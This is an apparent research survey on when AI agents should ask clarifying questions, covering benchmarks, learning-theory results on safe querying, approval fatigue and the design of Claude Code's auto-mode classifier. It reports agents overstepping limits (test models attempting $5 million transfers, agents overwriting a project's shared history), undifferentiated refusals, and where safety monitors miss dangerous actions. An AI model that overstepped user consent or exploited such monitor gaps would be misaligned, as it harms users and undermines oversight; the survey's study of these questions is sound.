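Whether a task would change anything also had surprisingly little effect on how often the models refused or asked for clarification. A judge model found refusals or requests for clarification in 63% of responses to tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 62% of responses to tasks that only called for information. The first figure should be clearly higher if the models took special care before destructive actions, as Anthropic advises. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

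The scores measure stopping in general, because a flat refusal counts the same as a good question. Each model also ran each task only once, so small differences between models mean little.

### Teaching a model when to ask

Prompting alone doesn't reliably teach a model when to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses questions about financial tables, about 16% of which are ambiguous. A typical ambiguous question asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table lists it for both 2018 and 2019. When prompted to choose between answering and asking, a 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. Training it on example conversations improved its answers, but it then never asked for clarification.

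Their method, CIGAsk, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns from a score for each. One part of the score is for how to ask:

reward for a question = log P(correct answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

A clarifying question earns a reward if the user's reply raises the probability that a language model gives to the correct answer. In one example, asking "Could you provide more context?" only got the user to repeat the request, and the model then gave a wrong figure. Asking which period the user meant got the reply "as of December 31, 2019", and the model then gave the correct figure. A frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training calculates the probability, so the standard doesn't shift as training continues. When the researchers let the model being trained score itself,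 it asked about only 23% of the ambiguous questions, down from 87%.

The other part of the score depends on whether the model asks at the right time. When a question is ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking for clarification and loses 0.3 for not asking. When a question is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for not asking. Without this part, the model asked about only 17% of the ambiguous questions, so the information reward alone did little to teach it when to ask.

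The full method raised the score for correct answers from 0.58 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the trained model also asked for clarification on about 26% of the clear questions. In 1,000 questions with 16% ambiguous, it would ask usefully about 140 times and needlessly about 218 times, so roughly three in five of its requests would be unnecessary.

The model learned when to ask from labels that people had attached to each question, marking it as ambiguous or clear. This is a workable way to teach it, but it relies on people having already judged when asking was needed. The bonus is also the same size whether a wrong guess would misstate a footnote or the year's profits, so the model doesn't learn to take the stakes into account.

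Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tried a method that needs no training. An agent that reports low confidence might have a difficult task or an unclear request, and only an unclear request calls for a question. Matsnev therefore prompted agents to rate, at each step, their confidence in their next action and how incomplete the request was. If the incompleteness rating reached 0.5, the agent had to ask.

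He tested this with five models on online shopping and household tasks, and removed details from half of the tasks. He measured F1, which combines the share of incomplete requests that the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were needed. On the household tasks, F1 was 73% higher when the agent reported the two numbers instead of a single confidence score. The extra reporting slightly lowered average success across all the tests, from 28.6% to 27.0%.

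The improvement looks less impressive when compared with always asking. When half the requests are incomplete, an agent that always asks gets an F1 of 0.67, while Matsnev's method averaged 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on the shopping tasks. Accuracy is a fairer measure because F1 favors constant asking. Always asking is right half the time, while his method was right 68% of the time on household tasks and 49% on shopping tasks, so it helped only with the household tasks.

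This difference may have more to do with the requests than with the models. "Put a mug somewhere" is plainly incomplete, but a request for shoes under $50 is incomplete only if the buyer cares about the colour, and many buyers don't. Matsnev knew that his simulated buyers cared, because he had deleted the colour from their requests. GPT-5.1 asked a question in response to only about a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests, and for some real buyers, not asking would have been the right decision.

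### Consequences that nobody mentioned

In most of these tests, the designers remove something from a complete request, so the right question is always about the request, and they already have the answer. But "move six centimetres to the right" and "tidy the shared folders" are complete requests. Both would score about zero for incompleteness on Matsnev's scale, so an agent using his method would have no reason to ask about the cat or the payroll spreadsheet.

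Some of the scoring rules would count such questions as mistakes. CIGAsk deducts 0.3 when the model asks about a clear request. A question about the payroll would lower CLARITI's score unless the full report mentioned it. The simulated user in *LHAW* tells the agent to use its best judgement on anything except the deleted details, so an agent that asked whether it could break the payroll links would learn nothing. These rules make sense for what the researchers were studying, but a developer who trained an agent on them alone might teach it not to ask about side effects.

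Liu and colleagues come closest to testing for them. Two of their eight categories cover actions with disproportionate consequences. In "high stakes" tasks, the agent can see the danger from the instructions or the descriptions of its tools. In "emergent risk" tasks, the danger appears only during the work, as it would with the payroll. On average, the models got 36% of the high-stakes pairs right and 55% of the emergent-risk pairs. The best model got 74% of the emergent-risk pairs right. The higher average on emergent risks is mildly encouraging for cases like the folders.

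Even in that test, the designers planted one discoverable danger in each task, and the agent could pass by refusing without naming the consequence. If an agent refuses to tidy the folders without saying why, the principal doesn't learn of the risk to the payroll and may tell it to go ahead.

Paired tasks could test whether an agent knows when to ask. In one version, a file in the shared folders would feed the payroll, and in the other it would feed a spreadsheet that nobody has opened for years. The instructions would be identical, and the simulated user would not know about either link. The agent would pass if it asked specifically about the payroll in the first version and moved the file without asking in the second. To write a few hundred such pairs, the designers would have to decide which side effects deserve a question, which would take the same knowledge of what people care about that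 they were testing for.

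## How many questions a guarantee of safety takes

Tests of current agents measure how often they ask, but not how often an agent would have to ask to be safe. Some theorists have studied that question using idealised agents. They specify what the agent knows at the start, whom it can ask and what counts as a disaster, then prove limits on its risk and on its query rate, the share of steps at which it asks. An agent that always asks is as safe as the person it asks, so a result is only interesting if the query rate falls towards zero the longer the agent works. The theorists also have to state everything the agent is given in advance, so readers can check how much of that is knowledge of someone's values.

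### A chance of disaster at every step

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that works through T steps. At each step it sees its situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which here means any irreparable harm, such as a crashed vehicle or a serious medical error. The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

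The chance of avoiding catastrophe over a whole run is the product of the chances at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of finishing without a catastrophe. Guarantees in learning theory usually require only that the average error per step shrink towards zero, but a small average risk can still add up to near-certain catastrophe over a long run. Plaut and colleagues therefore wanted the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run to approach the mentor's. The agent is then nearly as safe as its mentor, who may not be perfectly safe.

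An agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so it needs a way to apply an old answer to a new case. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that what the mentor did in a similar case is probably safe here too. They describe each situation by *n* numbers, so that any two situations *x* and *x′* are some distance apart, and require that:

| μ(*x*, mentor's action in *x*) − μ(*x*, mentor's action in *x′*) | ≤ L × distance between *x* and *x′*

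Here μ(*x*, *a*) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action *a* in situation *x*, and L is a constant. The closer the two situations are, the less the agent can lose by using the answer from one in the other.

### When the mentor's choices have no pattern

Local generalization alone doesn't guarantee safety. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any agent that asks its mentor questions at a rate that falls to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the run gets longer, even if the mentor never would.

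Suppose every situation is a point between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and a coin toss decides which. Both actions are safe at the edges of a section, and local generalization means the risk can rise no faster than a rate L. With L = 1, the risk of the wrong action peaks at 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the section and averages 1 in 40,000.

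If an agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, it asks none in at least 9,000 sections. It has to guess there, and half its guesses are wrong, for a total of about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance of getting through all those sections is less than 1 in 70,000, while the mentor is certain to get through.

Dividing the range more finely makes each answer less useful to the agent but each mistake less harmful. In the proof, the number of sections therefore grows faster than the number of questions but slower than the number of steps. The result holds even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of situations beforehand.

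In the collapse argument's worst case, what people want in one situation has nothing to do with what they want in the next. Each answer then covers only one situation, and an agent can be safe only by asking all the time or by already knowing everything. Human values have more pattern than coin tosses, and the positive theoretical result depends on that pattern.

### When the choices do have a pattern

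For the positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy, the rule that gives the mentor's action in every situation, belongs to a class of policies that the agent knows. The class can be infinite, but it can't be too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class allows every combination of answers. For example, the class of rules of the form "move unless the thing behind you weighs more than *w*" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule allows the machine to crush the heavier of two objects and spare the lighter. The class of coin-toss mentors has a VC dimension equal to the number of sections, which grows without limit.

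If the VC dimension is finite and the situations aren't too concentrated in places an adversary picks, both the extra risk and the query rate go to zero. A stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, gives the same result for any sequence of situations. The agent works like this:

1. It starts with a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the whole class, all with equal weight.
2. Every so often, at random, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of each candidate that would have acted differently.
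3. At other steps it draws one candidate, with heavier ones more likely, and looks at the action that candidate recommends.
4. It looks through its record of the mentor's answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that same action. If even that one is further away than a set threshold, the agent asks, and does what the mentor does.
5. Otherwise it acts without asking.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits the risk from each one. If one number is enough to describe a situation, making the run 1,000 times longer raises the limit on the number of mistakes about tenfold. But the designer also sets a tighter threshold for the longer run, which cuts the risk from each mistake to about a hundredth, so the limit on the total risk falls to about a tenth. Because the agent is allowed to make low-risk mistakes, it needs far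 fewer questions than the "knows what it knows" programs, which must never give an answer outside their margin.

### What makes two cases similar

The guarantee depends heavily on what counts as "similar". Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use the example of a spot on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a description that recorded only size would break the guarantee's assumption about similar cases, and a better description would have to represent the two spots as very different.

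In both papers the agent only needs to be able to find the distance from the present case to the nearest relevant one in its record. It doesn't need to know L or the feature embedding, which is the set of numbers that describes a situation. Plaut and colleagues compare finding this distance to detecting unfamiliar situations, and argue that it is easier than constructing a good description of the world.

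Someone still has to supply the distances. Suppose the machine once asked about moving six centimetres with a cushion behind it, and the mentor moved. Now there is a cat behind it. The mentor's action, staying still, avoids catastrophe with probability 1, and the action borrowed from the cushion case avoids it with probability 0. The left side of the inequality is therefore 1, so the cat and the cushion must be at least 1/L apart. If the machine measures distance by how things look to its camera, a sleeping cat and a cushion might be only 0.001 apart, and the assumption then holds only if L is at least 1,000. The limit on risk is proportional to L, so it would be too loose to be useful unless the run were enormously long.

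So a useful distance has to reflect which differences matter to people. That is knowledge of values, even if the agent can't put it into words, but it is less than a full set of values. The distance has to separate cats from cushions, but it doesn't have to specify what to do about either, because the mentor supplies that. It can also overstate differences without danger. If it treats a red cushion and a blue one as very different, the agent only asks an extra question.

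The check is also better than the plain novelty alarm, which would ignore a trapped cat because cats are common in houses. This agent records only the cases it has asked about and what the mentor did in each. To move, it needs a nearby case in which the mentor moved, however many cats it has seen. With a sensible measure of distance, there is no such case near the trapped cat.

### Irreversible actions and the price in questions

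The 2024 model compares the agent with a mentor who faces the same sequence of situations, but an agent's actions often determine which situations it meets next. The 2025 paper deals with this case. Its example is a choice between two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't find out which is which by trying one without risking being stuck with low reward. Many earlier guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that every mistake can be undone, or by judging the agent only on how well it does from wherever it ends up. Under the second approach, an agent that picked the bad door would count as doing perfectly well afterwards.

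Plaut and colleagues instead run the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards. They prove that the average gap per step and the query rate both go to zero, even with infinitely many possible situations, and believe this is the first such result. The proof relies on the agent never seeing its payoffs. Because its behaviour can't depend on them, its guarantee against catastrophe holds for every allowed definition of catastrophe at once, including those that treat drifting from the mentor's path as a catastrophe. An agent that avoids catastrophe under all these definitions stays close to that path and earns nearly the mentor's reward.

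The number of questions is the weak point. The algorithm asks at random at a rate of T^(−1/(2*n*+2)), on top of any questions about unfamiliar situations. This gives the following minimum rates:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation (*n*) | Query rate over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the rate down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

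Describing a house with a cat in it takes more than ten numbers, so in practice this agent would keep asking questions for most of the time it operates. The model also assumes a mentor who answers the millionth question as carefully as the first. Plaut and colleagues admit that their limits are "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large, and that the algorithm needs perfect distances, which nobody can supply yet.

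They suggest that an initial set of data could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking. This seems the most promising way out, and it amounts to giving the agent more knowledge at the start. Describing each situation with fewer numbers helps for the same reason. If only three facts about a room affect what the mentor would do, an agent that is told which three needs far fewer questions, but choosing them takes a good understanding of the mentor.

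### Asking when the leading hypotheses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that uses no measure of similarity. The agent imitates a demonstrator, who has the same role as the mentor. It has a collection of models of how the demonstrator behaves, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities whenever it sees her act. At each step it considers only the leading models. A model is included if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the likelier models. A smaller α includes more models and makes the agent more cautious.

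The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives it, and asks with the remaining probability. Suppose one leading model gives the demonstrator a 90% chance of moving and a 10% chance of staying still, and the other gives 60% and 40%. The agent moves with probability 60%, stays still with probability 10% and asks with probability 30%. If one model gave a 100% chance of moving and the other a 100% chance of staying still, the agent would always ask.

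Cohen and colleagues prove that the query rate fades over time, and that the true model stays among the leading ones with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is the agent's initial probability for the true model. They also prove that, as long as it does, an event that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the agent in charge. This matters for disasters because people already keep the worst ones rare. Raising the chance of a devastating event from one in a billion to 1% is much worse than raising the chance of an ordinary mishap from 1% to 2%, but the two count almost the same under a guarantee about average error.

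One experiment tested the agent on an imaginary travel agency with three clients, who quit if their restaurant recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The agent had about half a million models of the demonstrator to choose from. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked about 487 questions per run, and no client quit. Only three steps in eight call for a recommendation, so the agent asked a question on roughly 4% of those steps.

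The theorem guarantees far less than this. It bounds the sum of the agent's cubed query probabilities, and if all the models start out equally likely, the bound for the travel agency is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length anyway, so the bound has no effect.

The agent must start with a collection of models that includes the true one, a probability for each model, and a suitable α. None of these has to involve human values. The collection could be every program that runs within a certain time, with shorter programs given higher probabilities. This agent would start out knowing nothing about people, but it could still be safe because it would leave nearly every decision to the demonstrator until its models agreed.

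But the starting probability of the true model, *w*, would then be tiny, and the limit on questions grows roughly as the fourth power of 1/*w*. Each extra bit needed to describe the demonstrator multiplies that limit by 16. A collection of models based on how people actually behave would give the true model a much larger *w* and need far fewer questions. Cohen and colleagues also suggest letting the agent watch the demonstrator for a while before it acts, which has the same effect.

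The theorems assume that some model in the collection matches the demonstrator exactly, which the paper concedes won't be true in many real settings. The agent also ignores the stakes when deciding whether to ask. It would ask if its models disagreed about which napkin the demonstrator would pick, just as it would if they disagreed about whether she would crush a cat.

### Asking only about what a plan would change

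An agent could ask far fewer questions if it knew which facts the principal might care about. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe a robot that has to turn off a switch in another room. It knows how the house works and has a list of features, such as whether the carpet is clean, where each box stands and whether each door is open. The robot knows that some features are free to change and others are locked, and it treats the rest as locked until the user says otherwise.

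The robot can reach the switch in several ways:

- The quickest route crosses the carpet and dirties it.
- Two slower routes each move a box and open the second door.
- The slowest walks around the boxes and opens the second door.

To find which features to ask about, the robot first plans as if everything were allowed, and gets a route across the carpet. It then rules out the carpet and plans again, which gives a route that moves the first box and opens the second door. It keeps ruling out combinations of the features it has found until its plans involve no new ones. The robot then has four features to ask about: the carpet, two boxes and a door. A third box and a third door never appear in any best plan, so the robot has no reason to ask about them, even though it doesn't know whether it may touch them.

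If the robot may interrupt only once, to ask about a limited number of features, it works out the most it could lose by asking each possible question instead of another. It then asks the question with the smallest such loss. This method doesn't require any probabilities.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, study the case where the robot starts without a plan it knows is safe. The robot now needs a probability that each feature is free. It tries to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. Suppose two routes lead to the switch, and both go through a closed door. One then crosses a carpet, and the other requires moving a box. There is a 50% chance that the user allows opening the door, a 60% chance for crossing the carpet, and a 60% chance for moving the box. A robot that begins with whatever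 is most likely to be allowed asks about the carpet or the box first and needs 2.24 questions on average. Beginning with the door takes an average of 1.7, because a "no" there rules out both routes.

Of the four approaches, only this one handles a complete request with a hidden side effect while asking a modest number of questions. If "the payroll spreadsheet works" is on the list, an agent told to tidy the shared folders will find that its plan would change that feature, and it will ask. It doesn't need to know how much the payroll matters, or even that it matters more than the carpet.

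Somebody has to write the list, however. Zhang and colleagues mention that a robot might scare the cat or let it escape by leaving a door open, but their robot can avoid this only if the cat is one of its features. Otherwise, it will let the cat out without breaking any of its rules. If the designer lists everything, the robot has to ask even about the dust. A designer who leaves dust off the list has already judged that nobody minds what happens to it. So writing the list takes some knowledge of people's values, though only of what might matter to them and not of how much.

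An agent could perhaps begin with an incomplete list and add to it. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2020) gives a method for an agent that starts out unaware of factors critical to its success and discovers them through exploration and expert help. The method is guaranteed to approach near-optimal behaviour eventually. That is encouraging for jobs where early mistakes do little harm, but it doesn't rule out the agent harming a cat on its first day.

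### Counting surprises

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) counts corrections instead of questions. Its agent does a series of tasks for one person. The agent knows the goal of each task, such as parking a car between two others, but not how much weight the person gives to each of the values that stay the same from task to task, such as not boxing in the neighbours. The agent proposes a plan for each task. If the plan is worse than the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the person is surprised and shows the agent what they would have done.

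The agent keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains every set of weights that fits what it has seen so far, and it acts on the set at the centre. Each surprise rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the agent then draws the smallest new ellipsoid around what is left. With fifty weights, the new one is only guaranteed to be about 1% smaller in volume, but that is enough to limit the number of surprises. If there are *d* weights, each between −1 and 1, the number of surprises is at most:

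2*d*(*d* + 1) × ln(4√*d* / ε)

For fifty concerns and a tolerance of 0.01, this comes to about 40,500 surprises, however long the series of tasks goes on. No method can avoid every surprise if the tasks come in the worst possible order, and the construction in the proof suggests that about 170 would be unavoidable here. If the agent could invent the tasks itself, it would need only about seven demonstrations, because it could design each task to test all fifty weights at once. Each demonstration would still require fifty small choices from the person, or about 350 answers in total.

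The agent doesn't need to know how much weight the person gives each concern, but it does need the list of concerns in advance, and the person must trade them off in fixed proportions. The count leaves out much of the person's work, because they have to check every plan, including the good ones. If they check before the agent acts, every task includes a request for approval. If they check afterwards, any of the surprises could be harm already done, such as a crushed cat. Amin and colleagues argue that a bad plan shouldn't count as a mistake if the person doesn't recognise it as bad, which is hard to accept when the person is in another room and finds the cat an hour later.

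Their model also makes the collapse argument exact. They prove that once no possible task could surprise the person again, the agent's estimate of every weight must be correct to within ε. An agent that is safe on every possible task therefore has to know all of the person's values to that precision. An agent may need to know far less to be safe on the tasks that actually come up. If the person keeps setting the same task in the same surroundings, the agent can copy the first demonstration and never surprise them again, while knowing almost nothing about their other values.

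## What answering questions costs the person asked

Real principals, unlike the mentors in the theorems about falling query rates, get tired and have other things to do. Query burden is the time, attention and care a principal spends answering an agent's questions, and time is often the smallest part of it. A principal can approve a request in about a second without reading it, but the agent then acts on an approval that gives it no information about what the principal wants.

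### What an unread approval is worth

A "yes" is evidence that a plan is acceptable only if the person asked would have said "no" to a bad one. If that person approves everything, the agent should be as unsure after the answer as it was before.

In the cat example, when the chance that the principal minds is 1 in 1,000, asking is worth 0.90 to the machine if the principal always spots the problem. The value falls to 0.80 if they spot it nine times in ten, and to 0.20 if they spot it three times in ten. If they never spot it, asking is worth −0.10, which is worse than moving without asking. With these values, asking is worthwhile only if the principal would catch the problem more than about one time in ten.

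A person who approves a plan without reading it still gives permission. An agent may therefore go ahead with a doubtful plan that it would otherwise have held back from.

More questions can also mean fewer problems caught. The following numbers are invented. Suppose an agent makes 200 plans a day, and the principal would reject five of them after a proper reading:

| Plans the agent asks about | Bad plans among them | Chance that the principal spots each | Bad plans caught |
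|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 that look riskiest | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| All 200 | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 chosen at random | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Asking about the ten riskiest plans works best, even though the principal never sees two of the bad ones. Asking about all 200 would do better only if the principal still spotted more than 54% of the bad plans. But ten plans chosen at random would include a bad one only about one day in four. Asking about fewer plans therefore helps only if the agent already has a good idea of what its principal would reject.

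*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires as a coding agent asks for more reviews. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to 20%. With that number set at 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the system asked about all 125 actions in the simulation. The fewest, 42%, got through when it asked about 64% of the actions. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue, which he didn't measure in real people. About two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, where the best share to ask about is probably much lower.

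### How people respond to repeated requests

People who approve many requests tend to stop checking them, which is called approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both identify it as a core vulnerability.

The most direct measurements come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which the company defends a change to its own product. Users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show whether they read the requests carefully, because most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. So Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, once in each session, replaced a request's text with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused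 about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they probably had less reason to be careful than someone with files to lose. The decline within sessions is harder to explain that way. Asking would no longer be worthwhile at 5% with the values in the cat example.

Programmers report similar behavior, though they describe themselves more favorably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that checking everything defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

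Some requests would be hard to judge even for someone who isn't tired. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do almost anything.

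Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that it asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 35% of its stops offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% are to clarify a vague request, and 11% are to get approval. Users are probably less likely to answer a choice between two approaches without thinking, because they can't just say "yes". Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that agents' performance on coding tasks often levels off or falls as they ask more questions.

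### Drug alerts and unread notices

Hospitals have had problems with frequent software prompts for decades. When doctors prescribe a drug, software can warn them about allergies, wrong doses or interactions with other drugs. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of these alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals where the software raised about 4.4 million alerts and doctors overrode 95% of them. For inpatients, the software raised 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered.

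Doctors can override most alerts and still be thinking about them. In one intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors overrode 93% of dose alerts, and experts judged 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. In a study of outpatients, doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about kidney function, but only 29.4% of the overrides were appropriate. Doctors therefore wrongly dismissed about 10% of the dose alerts and 55% of the kidney alerts.

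Showing doctors fewer unimportant alerts may help. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers clinics that had screened out unimportant drug interaction alerts, and their doctors accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. That rate is higher than in many other studies, although the clinics may have differed in other ways. Of 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, 68.2% were judged appropriate.

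*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes of alert fatigue. People may have too much work to sort useful alerts from useless ones, or they may stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. An agent that asks fewer questions would help with both. Rewording a repeated question might help with the second, but it would leave people just as much to read.

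Many people agree to contracts and privacy notices without opening them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) cites Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor's 2008 study of the cost of reading privacy policies as evidence that repeated notices add up to a substantial burden. As an invented example, someone who received three new notices a day and spent ten minutes reading each would spend more than 180 hours a year on them. Clicking "I agree" without reading is sensible for most people, but it is almost no evidence of whether they accept the terms.

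### Bundles and plan summaries

An agent can interrupt people less by collecting its questions and asking them all at once. This also lets it wait for a convenient moment. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart to do something else.

Bundling questions doesn't reduce how much people have to read, and it tempts them to give one answer to everything. If 19 items in a bundle are harmless and one would delete the payroll, a tired person may approve all 20. Whoever groups the questions has to know which one should be asked separately.

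Plan summaries also save reading. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently don't approve plans by reflex. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the figure doesn't show that they catch dangers. Whoever writes the summary also has to know what the principal would object to.

### Rules set in advance

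Standing permissions let the principal answer a whole class of questions once. In Yan's study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Some approved every action individually, and others had an AI model choose which actions to send them for approval. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

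The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but they gave less protection. People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, while people who had set rules blocked 39.6%. The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. Only 15 unrequested actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

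The study simulated a single day with nothing at stake, and Yan can't explain why the rule-setters approved more. Their reluctance to commit themselves is understandable, since a firm rule requires a good guess about future cases, which nobody can make in general according to the collapse argument. But every private-information action in the study was unrequested. A rule of "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the task, yet only 10 of the 35 rule-setters chose it.

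People who do set standing rules may make them too broad. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule letting some kind of command run without asking them. It says 5% allow any command, and another 43% have rules broad enough to have much the same effect.

Somebody also has to decide which rule an action falls under. Yan built a system in which a language model sorts software tools into categories, then tested it with a simulated "never" rule for each category. The system failed to stop 14% of the tools that these rules should have blocked. If a principal forbids deletion, the rule protects them from a tool called "archive and clean" only if the model classifies it as a tool that deletes things.

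A spending limit is easier to apply because money can be counted. If a principal lets an agent spend up to $20 without asking, it can buy Yan's $12 travel insurance but has to ask about the $25 airport lounge pass. The principal only has to know how much they can afford to lose. The limit needs a daily total as well, or the agent could make a hundred small purchases without asking. A spending limit doesn't prevent losses that involve no spending, such as deleting somebody's only photographs of their grandmother.

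### Asking only before irreversible acts

Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions that agents took through its public API, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 200 actions a day would ask fewer than two questions a day if it asked only before irreversible actions. None of the other remedies saves the principal as much effort while still leaving the decision to them.

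The principal then depends on the agent's judgment of what can be undone. One of the unrequested actions in Yan's study was a public post saying the user was travelling. The user could delete the post, but a burglar might already have read it. An agent that moves a file and breaks the payroll can put the file back in seconds, but if nobody notices until Friday, the staff still go unpaid. Someone has to notice the harm in time, so part of the burden moves from approving actions to checking them afterwards.

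Backups make more actions reversible. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees relies on them and on Git, which keeps earlier versions of files. Yan suggests a short countdown before a reversible action so the user can cancel it. Backups and countdowns both spare the principal a question, but neither would help with a trapped cat.

### A second AI that answers for the person

In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code for most subscribers. In this mode, a second AI, the classifier, approves or blocks risky actions on the user's behalf. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It follows more than twenty rules about what to block, a list of exceptions, and a description of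 which systems belong to the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the 1,053 testers. The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so a tired person checking after the classifier would have caught very few of the commands it missed.

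The classifier did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. One user, for example, had asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Here the classifier failed at the last step of asking, which is applying an answer to a new case.

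Almost all of the knowledge of what matters is now in Anthropic's rules and the classifier's training. That seems to work fairly well for programming, where nearly everybody minds losing code or leaking passwords. It works less well for concerns specific to one person, unless they write them into the settings. The arrangement also gives the collapse argument some support. The company spared its users most of the questions by building in knowledge of much of what they would object to, though only for one kind of work.

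### Whether early questions are an investment

People who train a new assistant expect many questions in the first month and few in the sixth. If an agent learns the same way, answering its early questions can save the person time later. Saving a minute a day makes up for an hour of answering in two months, provided that the agent remembers the answers and the work stays similar.

Some evidence suggests that the burden of answering falls over time. At Anthropic, people intervened in a Claude Code session an average of 5.4 times in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Outside the company, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they haven't simply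 stopped paying attention.

These figures don't show that the agent learned what its users want, because the models improved over the same period and the users learned how the agent behaves. People may also give harder tasks to an agent they trust, and Claude asks more questions on harder tasks. The burden per task could then fall while the burden per day stays the same.

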